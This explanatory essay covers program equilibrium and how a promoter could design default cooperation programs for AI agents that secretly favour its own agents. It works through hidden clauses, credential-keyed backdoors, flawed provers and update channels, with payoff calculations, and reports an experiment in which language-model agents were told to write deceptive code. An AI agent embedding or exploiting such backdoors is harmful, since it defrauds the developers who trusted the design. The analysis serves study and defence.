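# Engineered salience and self-serving or backdoored default designs for cooperating AI agents

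## How can programs cooperate by reading each other's code, and why does the choice of design matter?

Two AI agents that can read each other's source code can cooperate in situations where people, or agents with private code, usually would not. A developer can write an agent that cooperates only if the other agent's code shows that it will cooperate in return, so the other side has little chance to exploit it. Many programs do this, but not all of them cooperate with one another. Developers who write their agents separately therefore need to choose compatible programs, and they may well adopt a *default design*, the cooperation program that developers use unless they have a reason to choose another.

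A company, research group or industry body supplies that default by publishing a design, distributing it or lobbying for it. This *promoter* may own agents that will use the design or interact with agents that do. A promoter who can make one design look like the obvious choice can pick one that gives its own agents more than other agents would get in the same position. The design's terms may state this advantage openly, or a hidden condition may create it. *Salience* is the degree to which an option stands out to those who must coordinate, and *engineered salience* is salience that an interested party has deliberately created.

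Researchers have written little directly about engineered salience in cooperation programs, so anyone studying it has to draw on the theory of games between programs, experiments on coordination, the economics of technical standards and computer security. The theory of games between programs is the natural starting point because it explains why developers have a choice of designs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

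The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 more (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and leaves the other player with 3 less. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Oesterheld, of Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same game as a choice between taking $1 for oneself and giving a stranger $3. Both players take the dollar and end up with $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by giving. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices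 where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other's source code and then chooses an action for its player. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, player 1 receives u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game and p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ takes after reading p₂. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term program equilibrium in 2004. The definition has not changed much since. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) still builds on it, now with computer-checked proofs.

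The setting is artificial, but less so for software than for people. On the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations and publishes the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models play such games by writing Python programs that parse each other's code before acting. Firms whose trading programs compete for the same money have good reason to keep them secret, so the theory fits best where both sides stand to gain from letting the other read their code.

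### Exact copies, and programs that look for proofs

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the text of its counterpart's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each receives 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

A program that cooperates only with identical code will defect over one extra space or comment. Harmless differences of style also cause defection: if one developer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", their agents defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) write in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible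 cliques". A developer could add a list of approved counterparts, but Barasz and colleagues reject this patch as brittle and opaque because somebody outside the program has to decide who goes on the list. Looser textual tests can be worse. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament many programs looked for a particular word in the counterpart's code, and that the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

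A more robust program, called a *fair bot*, cooperates when it establishes, by proof or simulation, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. The proof-based version is called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof that the counterpart, given DUPOC's code, will cooperate, and defects if it doesn't find one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no counterpart can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

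Two copies of DUPOC also cooperate when they meet, but this outcome is much less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and neither has a rule for going first, so it seems that both searches must run out and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints got it wrong at first, himself included.

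The reason is a result in logic, Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, then P is true, because each program would find a proof that its counterpart cooperates and, following its code, would cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional by working through the two programs. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. The theorem is strange because it means that the system can prove such a conditional only for statements it can already prove, whereas one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to do so for any statement.

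No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length, and showed that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two programs may have different limits, authors and programming languages.

It matters a great deal whether a program searches for proof of cooperation or proof of defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a mirror image of DUPOC that cooperates *unless* it finds proof that its counterpart will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than DUPOC's, so how friendly a design sounds is a poor guide to how it behaves. The argument that two copies of DUPOC will cooperate still holds when "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which means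 that two copies of the mirror-image program prove that they will defect and then do so.

Critch and colleagues also propose CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program similar to DUPOC that needs to prove only a weaker statement. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its counterpart will too. This is easy to prove against a copy of itself, since both halves of the conditional are then the same statement.

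DUPOC cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets a payoff of 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues take this drawback seriously and propose an alternative, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first, which DUPOC also looks for, is a proof that the counterpart cooperates with it. The second is a proof that the counterpart defects against a program that always defects, which an unconditional cooperator does not do. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms, namely ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. This is because a fair bot defects against a constant defector only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. Proving that it will fail requires ruling out that its search finds a proof of something false, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.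 With the stronger axioms, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with fair bots, defects against unconditional cooperators, and remains unexploitable.

It is debatable whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues point out that much of the world behaves like an unconditional cooperator without being an agent, and that people feel no obligation to repay a cold virus for not being more harmful. Oesterheld is less sure. He tells AXRP that an owner who understands the game might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and programs that check how their counterpart treats one. A player who defects against the unconditional cooperator would then lose to the other programs. It is also uncertain how much of this theory applies to real machines. Critch and colleagues could not say whether existing logic is enough to give every program in the PrudentBot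 family a version with limited proof search.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a program are practical only if the program is fairly easy to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that such proofs may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. A program can instead run its counterpart and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and the process never ends.

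In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a simple way to keep programs from simulating each other forever, the ε-grounded fair bot. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the program cooperates without looking at its counterpart. Otherwise it simulates the counterpart playing against the ε-grounded fair bot and copies the counterpart's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops as soon as one program in it cooperates without simulating. Every program above it copies that cooperation, so both original programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move.

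The unconditional part is a small gift to defectors, which is why ε cannot be too large. Suppose the counterpart always defects. With probability ε it meets cooperation and receives 4. With probability 1 − ε the fair bot simulates it, sees defection and defects, and the counterpart receives 1. On average it earns

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

A counterpart that cooperates earns 3, and one that defects earns 1 + 3ε, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 2/3. A counterpart that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε). If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so full cooperation earns the most.

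Within that limit, the developer must choose between fewer nested simulations and a lower payoff for a constant defector. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average is nine and the defector earns 1.3. At ε = 0.5, the average falls to one, but the defector earns 2.5. The theory gives no single correct value of ε.

### Many equilibria, and how far the designs agree

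Every design so far has aimed at mutual cooperation, but Tennenholtz proved that program games allow far more outcomes than this. His result is a *folk theorem*, which describes everything players could sustain in equilibrium. In the form that Cooper and colleagues give, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces them. A player's guaranteed minimum is the payoff it can still secure when all the others do their worst against it, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

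In the proof, each program compares its text with the others'. If all the players submitted the same program, it plays its assigned part; otherwise it punishes. The assigned parts need not be equal. In Oesterheld's example for AXRP, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the full-time cooperator earns 1.8 on average and the part-time cooperator 3.4. This is stable because a full-time cooperator who submitted a different program would face constant defection and earn at most 1. The shared program could even have the favoured player cooperate only a third of the time. That player would then earn about 3.67, while the other would earn exactly 1 and still gain nothing by switching programs.

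Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about this folk theorem, though game theorists tend to treat such theorems as good news. It means that almost anything can happen, including outcomes that are very bad for some of the players. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to coordinate on one. The theorem is also useful to a promoter, because an uneven design can be just as stable as an even one. The fact that nobody abandons a design is therefore no evidence that it is fair.

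The need for a single standard seems less pressing when players choose robust designs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that any two of the four robust designs described above (DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded fair bot) cooperate with each other, and that every such pair is a program equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies is compatible with none of them.

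| Design | Cooperates if | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | the counterpart's code is identical | defects | defects |
| DUPOC | it can prove that the counterpart cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| CIMCIC | it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | it can prove that the counterpart cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector | defects | defects |
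| ε-grounded fair bot | a random draw (probability ε) or its simulation of the counterpart comes out as cooperation | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

The result requires a modified PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot needs proof that its counterpart defects against a constant defector, but the ε-grounded fair bot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot a threshold θ, so that it only needs to prove that the counterpart defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The four designs cooperate if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, a PrudentBot with a threshold of 0.9 cooperates. With a threshold of 0.95, it defects and earns 1.3 while the fair bot earns 0.9, although both could have earned 3. Developers therefore still have to agree roughly on a number, but this is much less than agreeing on a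 common program text.

### Where a common choice is still necessary

The compatibility result depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma having an obvious target, mutual cooperation, which all four designs aim at even though uneven outcomes like the 60 per cent arrangement also exist. Many other games have several efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse, and none of these is an obvious target. Barasz and colleagues observe that the natural counterparts of their programs turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't help solve it. They add that it is harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize than two agents agreeing to cooperate.

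Suppose that two companies' purchasing agents can save 100 by ordering together. One agent will join if it can prove that the other accepts an equal split. The other will join if it can prove that the first accepts a split proportional to order size. Both programs are robust in every sense discussed so far, and neither can be exploited. But if the orders differ in size, neither agent finds its proof and the saving is lost. Either rule would have been better for both companies than no deal, but the equal split favours the smaller buyer and the proportional split favours the larger one.

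Larger groups also require technical choices. In a three-player game, an ε-grounded fair bot that simulated both of the others would start more simulations than it finished unless ε were at least one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same public sequence of random numbers, so that all the simulations stop at the same point. Their programs can then reach essentially every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. But the players have to coordinate on where the random numbers come from and how to use them, as Oesterheld concedes on AXRP. If the players pick somewhat different values of ε, the programs still stop, but their behavior is harder to predict.

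Developers cannot settle such questions by searching for the best program, because no program does best against every possible counterpart. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, somebody could write a program that cooperates with everything except X. Sometimes the developers can agree on a design. When they write at different times, or do not know whose agents theirs will meet, they have to guess what the others will choose, knowing that the others are guessing too.

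The economist Thomas Schelling studied guesses of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City on a certain day, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was no better for meeting than many other places, but people chose it because they expected others to choose it. An option chosen for this reason is called a *focal point*. Later experiments tested how well focal points work when people want different things.

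Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and the trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central. What stood out to them depended on what they had seen before, and another group might have settled on another place. Presumably, nobody had put the information booth there to influence the answer. But someone writes each cooperation program, and the programs developers have seen before they choose one depend on what people have published, recommended or built into their tools. If developers adopt the design that stands out, those people may be able to influence which one they adopt.

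## How could a cooperation program favour the agents of those who promote it?

A promoter can build a default design that favours some agents, called *insiders*, over any other agents that use or meet the design, called *outsiders*. A *tilt* is any feature of a design that gives insiders more than outsiders would get in the same position. It can be in the stated terms, in a concealed part of the program, or in something outside the program that the program relies on.

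An *open tilt* is one visible in the stated terms, such as an uneven division of gains. A *hidden clause* is a concealed or disguised condition that makes the design treat insiders better. The tilt can also be in a component the program depends on, such as a prover (software that searches for proofs), a code library, a registry of who owns which agent, or an update channel. Outsiders can find an open tilt by reading the terms and may find a hidden clause by reading the code closely, but reading the program won't reveal a tilted component.

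### Open tilts: choosing the principle of division

Uneven terms are easier to defend when they follow from a general principle, and bargaining theory has several. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, used four of them in a laboratory game at the University of Michigan. Two players each name a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The payoffs are lottery tickets, each giving a one per cent chance at $10. Player I can get at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5. The experimenters shaped the set of possible deals so that the four principles would lead to clearly different deals.

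| Principle | What it selects | Player I | Player II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increments | the best deal in which both gain the same amount | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to the most each player could get | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Nash | the largest product of the two gains | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Utilitarian | the largest sum of the two gains | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

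All four solutions are respectable. Binmore and colleagues associate equal increments with the philosopher John Rawls, because in this game it also does the most for the worse-off player, and the utilitarian solution with the economist John Harsanyi. The other two are named after the theorists who proposed them. A promoter who expects its agents to be player I can publish a utilitarian default, truthfully explain that no other rule creates as much value, and collect 9.9 tickets instead of 4.1. If it expects them to be player II, it can publish an equal-increments default and truthfully explain that this treats both sides alike.

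The disadvantaged player has little reason to resist once such a default is in place. If player I's program demands 9.9, player II can ask for 2.1 or get nothing. As Binmore and colleagues note, every efficient division that leaves both players at least as well off as no deal is a Nash equilibrium of this demand game. That depends on both players knowing exactly which deals are possible. If the limit is slightly uncertain, only divisions close to the Nash solution remain in equilibrium, so uncertainty about the size of the gains puts some limit on how far a tilt can go. (Binmore and colleagues used the game to find out whether they could train people to start from any of the four divisions.)

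A promoter can also keep the principle and change its inputs. Equal increments and the utilitarian rule both compare the players' gains, so they need a common unit. In the laboratory, that unit was the lottery ticket. Two companies' agents may have no natural common unit, in which case whoever writes the default has to choose one. Suppose the default counts each of player II's tickets as two, on the grounds that player II is the smaller firm and needs them more. "Equal gains" now means that player I gets twice as many tickets as player II, so the deal moves from (4.1, 4.1) to (6.8, 3.4). The adjustment sounds generous to the smaller firm but leaves it with 0.7 fewer tickets. Under the utilitarian rule, the same adjustment helps the smaller firm, moving the deal from (9.9, 2.1) to (8.4, 2.9). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not depend on the units.

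Another such input is what each player would get without a deal, which was zero for both in the experiment. If the default credited player I with an outside option worth 2 tickets, equal increments would give about 5.7 to player I and 3.7 to player II, since each would gain 3.7 over having no deal. A developer who reads only the words "both sides gain equally" would miss all of this, even though the published terms include every number.

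It is not always clear whether terms of this kind are biased. The utilitarian default gives 9.9 tickets to any player I, whoever owns it, so in one sense it treats insiders and outsiders in the same position identically. In the experiment, the subjects switched roles, so nobody was always player I. The utilitarian rule looks worst for player II, but a subject who spent half the games in each role would average 6.0 tickets a game under it, compared with 5.65 under Nash, 5.1 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 4.1 under equal increments.

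Now suppose that a company's agents are player I in nine encounters out of ten, perhaps because the company runs the marketplace and its agents nearly always sell. Under the utilitarian rule, they average 9.12 tickets and the agents they meet average 2.88. The terms have not changed, but an agent's role is now a good proxy for its owner. It seems more sensible to compare owners across the encounters their agents actually have than to compare them role by role. On that test, the utilitarian default is tilted in the marketplace, although it was not in the laboratory. Judging whether a default is tilted therefore requires knowing who usually fills each role as well as the terms, and the promoter may know who fills the roles better than anyone else.

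If the bargaining set were symmetrical between the players rather than lopsided, all four principles would permit the same equal division. This kind of open bias is therefore a danger mainly where the parties differ in size, in what they contribute or in what they could earn elsewhere. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, a promoter would struggle to justify anything other than mutual cooperation, so it would have to conceal any advantage for its own agents.

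### A hidden clause in a fair bot

A hidden clause has a *trigger*, the input or property of a counterpart that activates it. Suppose a promoter publishes a default that is a fair bot with an added clause that makes it cooperate, without any further check, with every program that bears a certain mark. The promoter's own agents, the insiders, bear the mark. An insider defects against any program that contains the clause, and that program cooperates anyway. With another insider, or with a *clean* fair bot that lacks the clause, the insider behaves like an ordinary fair bot and both sides cooperate. If it defected against a clean fair bot, the fair bot would defect too, and the insider would get 1 instead of 3.

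This resembles how PrudentBot treats unconditional cooperators, except that the insider tests whether the counterpart would cooperate with a *marked* defector. Users of the default cooperate unconditionally with marked programs and act as fair bots toward everyone else, so they pass all the tests that an unmarked program would be likely to apply.

The payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents meet at random. A share s of them are insiders and the rest use the default. A default user gets 3 from another default user and 0 from an insider, and an insider gets 4 from a default user and 3 from another insider. On average,

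default user: 3(1 − s) + 0s = 3(1 − s)

insider: 4(1 − s) + 3s = 4 − s.

A single clean fair bot in the same population gets 3 from everybody.

| Share of insiders | Default user earns | Insider earns | Clean fair bot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 3.99 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3 |

The scheme works best for a small group. When one agent in a hundred is an insider, each insider earns almost one point more than a clean fair bot, while each default user loses one per cent of its income. Few users would notice so small a loss, because results also vary for other reasons. The scheme is also a wasteful way to take income from others, since a default user loses three points for every point an insider gains in this game. Once insiders make up more than two thirds of the population, default users earn less than 1 point and would do better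 to defect against everyone.

If a share c of the agents run clean fair bots, an insider earns 4 − s − c, which equals 3 plus the share of agents that run the default. The promoter's profit per encounter therefore depends on how many developers adopt the default. This gives the promoter a motive for engineered salience, because the clause earns nothing if nobody uses the design.

Two copies of the default are not a program equilibrium, because both players earn 3 and either could earn 4 by switching to a marked program that defects. The uneven arrangements that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows survive even when every player understands them, whereas a hidden clause survives only while the people who run the program do not know what is in it. The theory of program games rules out this ignorance by assuming that players know what is in the programs they choose, but developers who download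 a default may not.

A user who notices the clause gains by deleting it. The clean version still earns 3 from users who keep the default, and it earns 3 instead of 0 from insiders. The gain is immediate and doesn't depend on what others do, so users don't need to coordinate. They also lose no partners by deleting the clause, whereas users often stay with a bad technical standard because leaving would cut them off from everybody else. But users might not think to look for the clause, because the default does well by the most obvious comparison. At s = 0.1, a default user earns 2.7, far more than the 1 it would earn without cooperation. The loss of 0.3 is visible only in comparison with a clean fair bot.

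The closest experiment on misleading code involves opponents rather than suppliers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some language-model agents to deceive when it was to their advantage, including through the way their code looked. According to another language model that served as judge, only these agents often wrote programs that seemed mainly meant to mislead. They gained moderately more from agents instructed to play honestly. But the honest agents had reason to distrust their opponent, could read its previous program before every new round, and could rewrite their own. Someone who installs a default and never opens it again has none of these protections, so the modest gains in the experiment are weak evidence about how much a supplier could gain from a hidden clause.

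### Marks that others can copy

Agents in a program game read each other's code, which is a problem for the promoter. If the mark is a string of text that the default checks for, any reader can find the string and copy it. An outsider who does so gets 4 from every default user. Suppose outsiders do this until half of all agents are marked and behave as insiders do. The table then applies to the marked agents as a group, so they earn 3.5 each and the remaining users earn 1.5. The original insiders have lost much of their advantage, and default users now lose too much for the losses to be overlooked.

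Biologists and economists have studied a similar problem involving signals. Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, called his version the "secret handshake". In it, agents inherit their strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common. Such a population can get stuck on a strategy that earns everyone less than another would. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone else chooses B, a lone agent who chooses A earns nothing, and its strategy dies out.

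*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes a mutant that uses a signal to invade a population that plays B. Giving the signal doesn't reduce the mutant's payoff. The mutant plays A when its counterpart gives the signal and B when it doesn't. It earns 1 against the old population, the same as everybody else, and 2 against its own kind, so it spreads. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the improvement is only temporary. Mutants who cooperate with fellow signallers can invade a population of defectors, but once they are common, a newer mutant can give the signal, defect, and earn 4 from each of them.

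Fair bots avoid this weakness because they check what a counterpart will do and ignore signals. The hidden clause restores the weakness, but only in the default users. Insiders are still safe from copyists, because an insider acts like a fair bot toward other marked programs and defects against any that will defect.

The promoter therefore needs a mark that others cannot find or cannot reproduce. A *backdoor* is a hidden clause with a trigger that only its creator, or those the creator tells, can readily produce. Secrecy alone protects a backdoor poorly when everyone can read the code. A credential is better, because anyone can check some kinds, such as digital signatures, but only the holder of a secret key can issue them. Backdoored cryptographic standards have the same structure. An outsider might still collect an insider's payoff by submitting a complete copy of the insider's program,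 including the credential. To prevent this, the promoter would have to tie the credential to the agent's owner as well as to its code.

Credentials also blur the line between a hidden clause and an open tilt. Suppose the documentation of a default states that it "extends trust to certified agents", and the promoter does the certifying. Anybody can read this condition, but a developer would probably take it for a safety feature and assume that certified agents have passed some test of good behaviour, when in fact they are the ones that defect. A clause is hidden if a competent reader of the terms could not work out the payoffs, so this one is hidden even though its wording is public. If the documentation added that certified agents may defect against their hosts, the clause would be an open tilt, and presumably nobody would adopt it.

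### The Southampton team

Programs that recognise their own kind and favour a chosen few have already won a well-known contest. In 2004 researchers reran Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, twenty years after tit for tat had made them famous. Each entrant could now submit several programs, and in part of the contest random errors reversed some of the moves. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the winning entry, which they designed at the University of Southampton, in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. They entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all, which was just over half of the 223 in the tournament. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* in *Wired*, put the number at 60, but the designers' own figure is more credible and matches the count by two rival entrants, Slany and Kienreich,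 in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

These programs could not read each other's code or exchange messages, so they identified themselves by their opening moves. Each played a fixed sequence of seven moves, with cooperation standing for 1 and defection for 0. When two ordinary members of a team recognised each other, they cooperated for the rest of the game. When a member recognised its team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, so in this tournament the leader scored 5 points a round and the member scored none. Ordinary members always defected against strangers, while the leader of the winning team played tit for tat with them.

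In the league with standard rules, Southampton programs took the first three places. In Slany and Kienreich's table, the winner has 117,057 points and the best non-Southampton program has 100,611. Rogers and colleagues report a winning margin of 13 per cent over the best competitor, evidently for the league with random errors. According to Grossman, the bottom of the table was full of Southampton programs that had sacrificed their own scores. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told her that they had entered far too many and that about 20 would have been enough. No rule forbade any of this, and the university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described the agents as colluding.

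The later analysis supports Jennings about the numbers. Rogers and colleagues ran teams of various sizes against 18 standard strategies, with one move in ten going wrong. A leader with one supporter did about as well as the best opponent, and the team supplied the overall winner in 48 per cent of tournaments. This rose to 86 per cent with two supporters and 96 per cent with four. With four supporters, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round. An independent program that played tit for tat, the leader's own strategy against strangers, averaged 2.10, so the four supporters raised the leader's score by 22 per cent.

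Much of the analysis concerns the length of the recognition sequence, a problem that any trigger has. If the sequence is too short, strangers will set it off by accident, and if it is too long, teammates are likely to make errors in playing it. A team needs two sequences, one for the leader and one for members, out of 2^L possible sequences of L moves, so a team player correctly rejects a stranger with probability 1 − 2/2^L. When one move in ten goes wrong, two teammates recognise each other with probability 0.9^(2L), because both have to play all L moves correctly. Under these conditions, the best length for a sequence without error correction is three moves, which gives a 75 per cent chance of rejecting a stranger and a 53 per cent chance of recognising a teammate. The seven-move sequence of 2004 carried a four-digit code word with enough redundancy to correct one wrong move, which raised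 the chances to about 88 and 72 per cent. For the 2005 tournament the team used fifteen moves, with up to three errors corrected, and reached 94 and 89 per cent.

Recognition is easier for programs that read code, because a mark in the text is not subject to random errors and checking it uses up no rounds of play. A promoter can therefore make the mark so long that no other program will ever contain it by chance. Outsiders then have almost no chance of discovering the clause by triggering it accidentally.

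The Southampton designers also had to worry about copyists. Member programs kept watching a supposed teammate and began to defect if it did. A rival could still have exploited them by learning the leader's sequence, but it had little chance to, because each program met each other program only once and ordinary members used a different sequence. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler "handshake" strategy that has no such protection. It defects once, cooperates once, and then cooperates for good with any program that has done the same. The paper compares the two moves to a password that works for anyone who knows it or guesses it by luck. A program that chose its first two moves at random would match it one time in four.

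The tournament differs from a tilted default mainly in who bears the losses. Southampton wrote all 112 programs and cared only about whether one of them came first, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to run the losing ones. The marked fair bot works only if other people run the losing programs. Slany and Kienreich calculate that a leader served by m of the n players, and playing fairly with everybody else, earns a total of 3(n − m) + 5m points per round of play, so its lead over a fair player grows with the share of the population that serves it. The insider's payoff in the marked-program example has the same form. A tournament team increases m by entering more programs, and a promoter increases it by getting more developers to adopt the default.

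A tournament also rewards rank, so Southampton's members defected against all strangers to lower rivals' scores and help their leader come first. A company that wants revenue has no such reason to attack outsiders who can defend themselves, and the insiders in the example cooperate with clean fair bots because they do better that way. A tilted default is therefore less conspicuous than the Southampton team, which defected against every outsider.

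Whether the losing side would last is less certain. Li and colleagues argue that the Southampton scheme fails when successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear, because the self-sacrificing members die out and leave their leaders with nobody to exploit. Their design avoids this by turning leaders into servants at random, with a probability of 0.7 in each generation. Rogers and colleagues found that members who sacrifice for a leader need not die out. In their error-prone tournaments, ordinary members of a team of five scored about 2.29, above the best outsider's 2.22, because they gained more by cooperating reliably with each other than they lost to the leader. By analogy, users might stay with a default that favours its promoter as long as insiders are few, and a promoter who lost some users could replace them with new adopters. Neither paper covers programs whose owners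 could find out what was happening and switch.

An episode from the 2005 contest shows how hard it can be to tell whether a program contains a hidden clause. In a league that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich's entry came second, 1.2 per cent behind a program called APavlov. They found two very weak programs that went on cooperating with APavlov while it defected, which looked like a disguised team. But the same two programs did this with Slany and Kienreich's own entry, and they "solemnly declare" that they had arranged nothing of the kind. The most likely explanation is that both leading programs make conciliatory moves to escape from mutual defection, and that these moves happened to make the weak programs switch to unconditional cooperation. Slany and Kienreich eventually decided that APavlov's advantage was probably not arranged either. The weak programs behaved exactly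 as they would have if someone had written a clause to favour the two leaders, so the record of moves cannot settle whether anyone had written and concealed one.

### Tilts outside the program's text

A promoter can also leave the default's own code clean and rely on a flaw in its prover. DUPOC is safe from exploitation only if its proof system proves nothing false. If the prover accepts a false proof that insiders will cooperate, every copy of DUPOC that uses the prover will cooperate with insiders while the insiders defect. The payoffs are the same as with the mark, and a developer who checks every line of DUPOC's own code will find nothing wrong.

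The prover can favour insiders without accepting anything false, because real provers stop searching at some limit and handle some styles of code better than others. Suppose the default's prover always finishes in time on programs in the promoter's preferred format but fails on one in five programs in other formats. When a search fails, the default defects, and a fair bot on the other side then defects as well. Insiders earn 3 from default users, while outsiders earn 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average. The definition of a tilt depends on what insiders get, so this counts as one even if nobody intended it. It would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering, because people naturally test their tools on their own code first.

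Designs that simulate their counterparts depend on random numbers, which the versions for larger groups take from a shared public source. Anyone who could predict those numbers would know when a program was about to cooperate blindly, and could defect at that moment. The program's text would be the same for insiders and outsiders, and only the supplier of the random numbers could favour anyone.

A promoter who runs an identity registry can favour its own agents more directly, by admitting them at once and keeping others waiting. A default that cooperates only with registered agents will then favour insiders, even though none of its conditions mention them. An honest operator can also be wrong about who owns an agent. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich submitted a program to help their main entry, using the name of an invented Romanian student, a free email account and deliberate spelling mistakes.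 The organisers accepted it without noticing the connection. A registry operator who accepted such an applicant's claims without checking them would list an insider as an independent party.

Whether a planted flaw is a hidden clause or a tilted component depends on what counts as part of the program. One workable rule is to count everything that the parties can read before play begins. If the default comes with its own fixed copy of the prover, counterparts and users can read the two together as one long program, so a flaw planted in that prover is a hidden clause. If the default instead calls whatever version the supplier currently offers, the same flaw lies outside the text that the agents exchange and is a tilted component. Under this rule, a promoter can turn a hidden clause into a tilted component by moving a few lines of code onto a server.

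An update channel is harder still to classify. The default may have even terms, clean code and sound components when outsiders inspect it, but the promoter can add a clause favouring insiders the following week, and users who install updates automatically will receive it without making any decision. There is no tilt until that happens, because insiders do not yet get more than anyone else, but the channel already gives the promoter an option that outsiders lack. Users can remove that option by freezing the version they have inspected, but they will then miss later repairs, including repairs to flaws that others could exploit.

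## Can someone make their preferred design the one everybody expects?

To get a tilted default adopted, a promoter only has to convince developers that other developers will use it, even if none of them think it is the best or fairest design.

### The crown and the arbitrator

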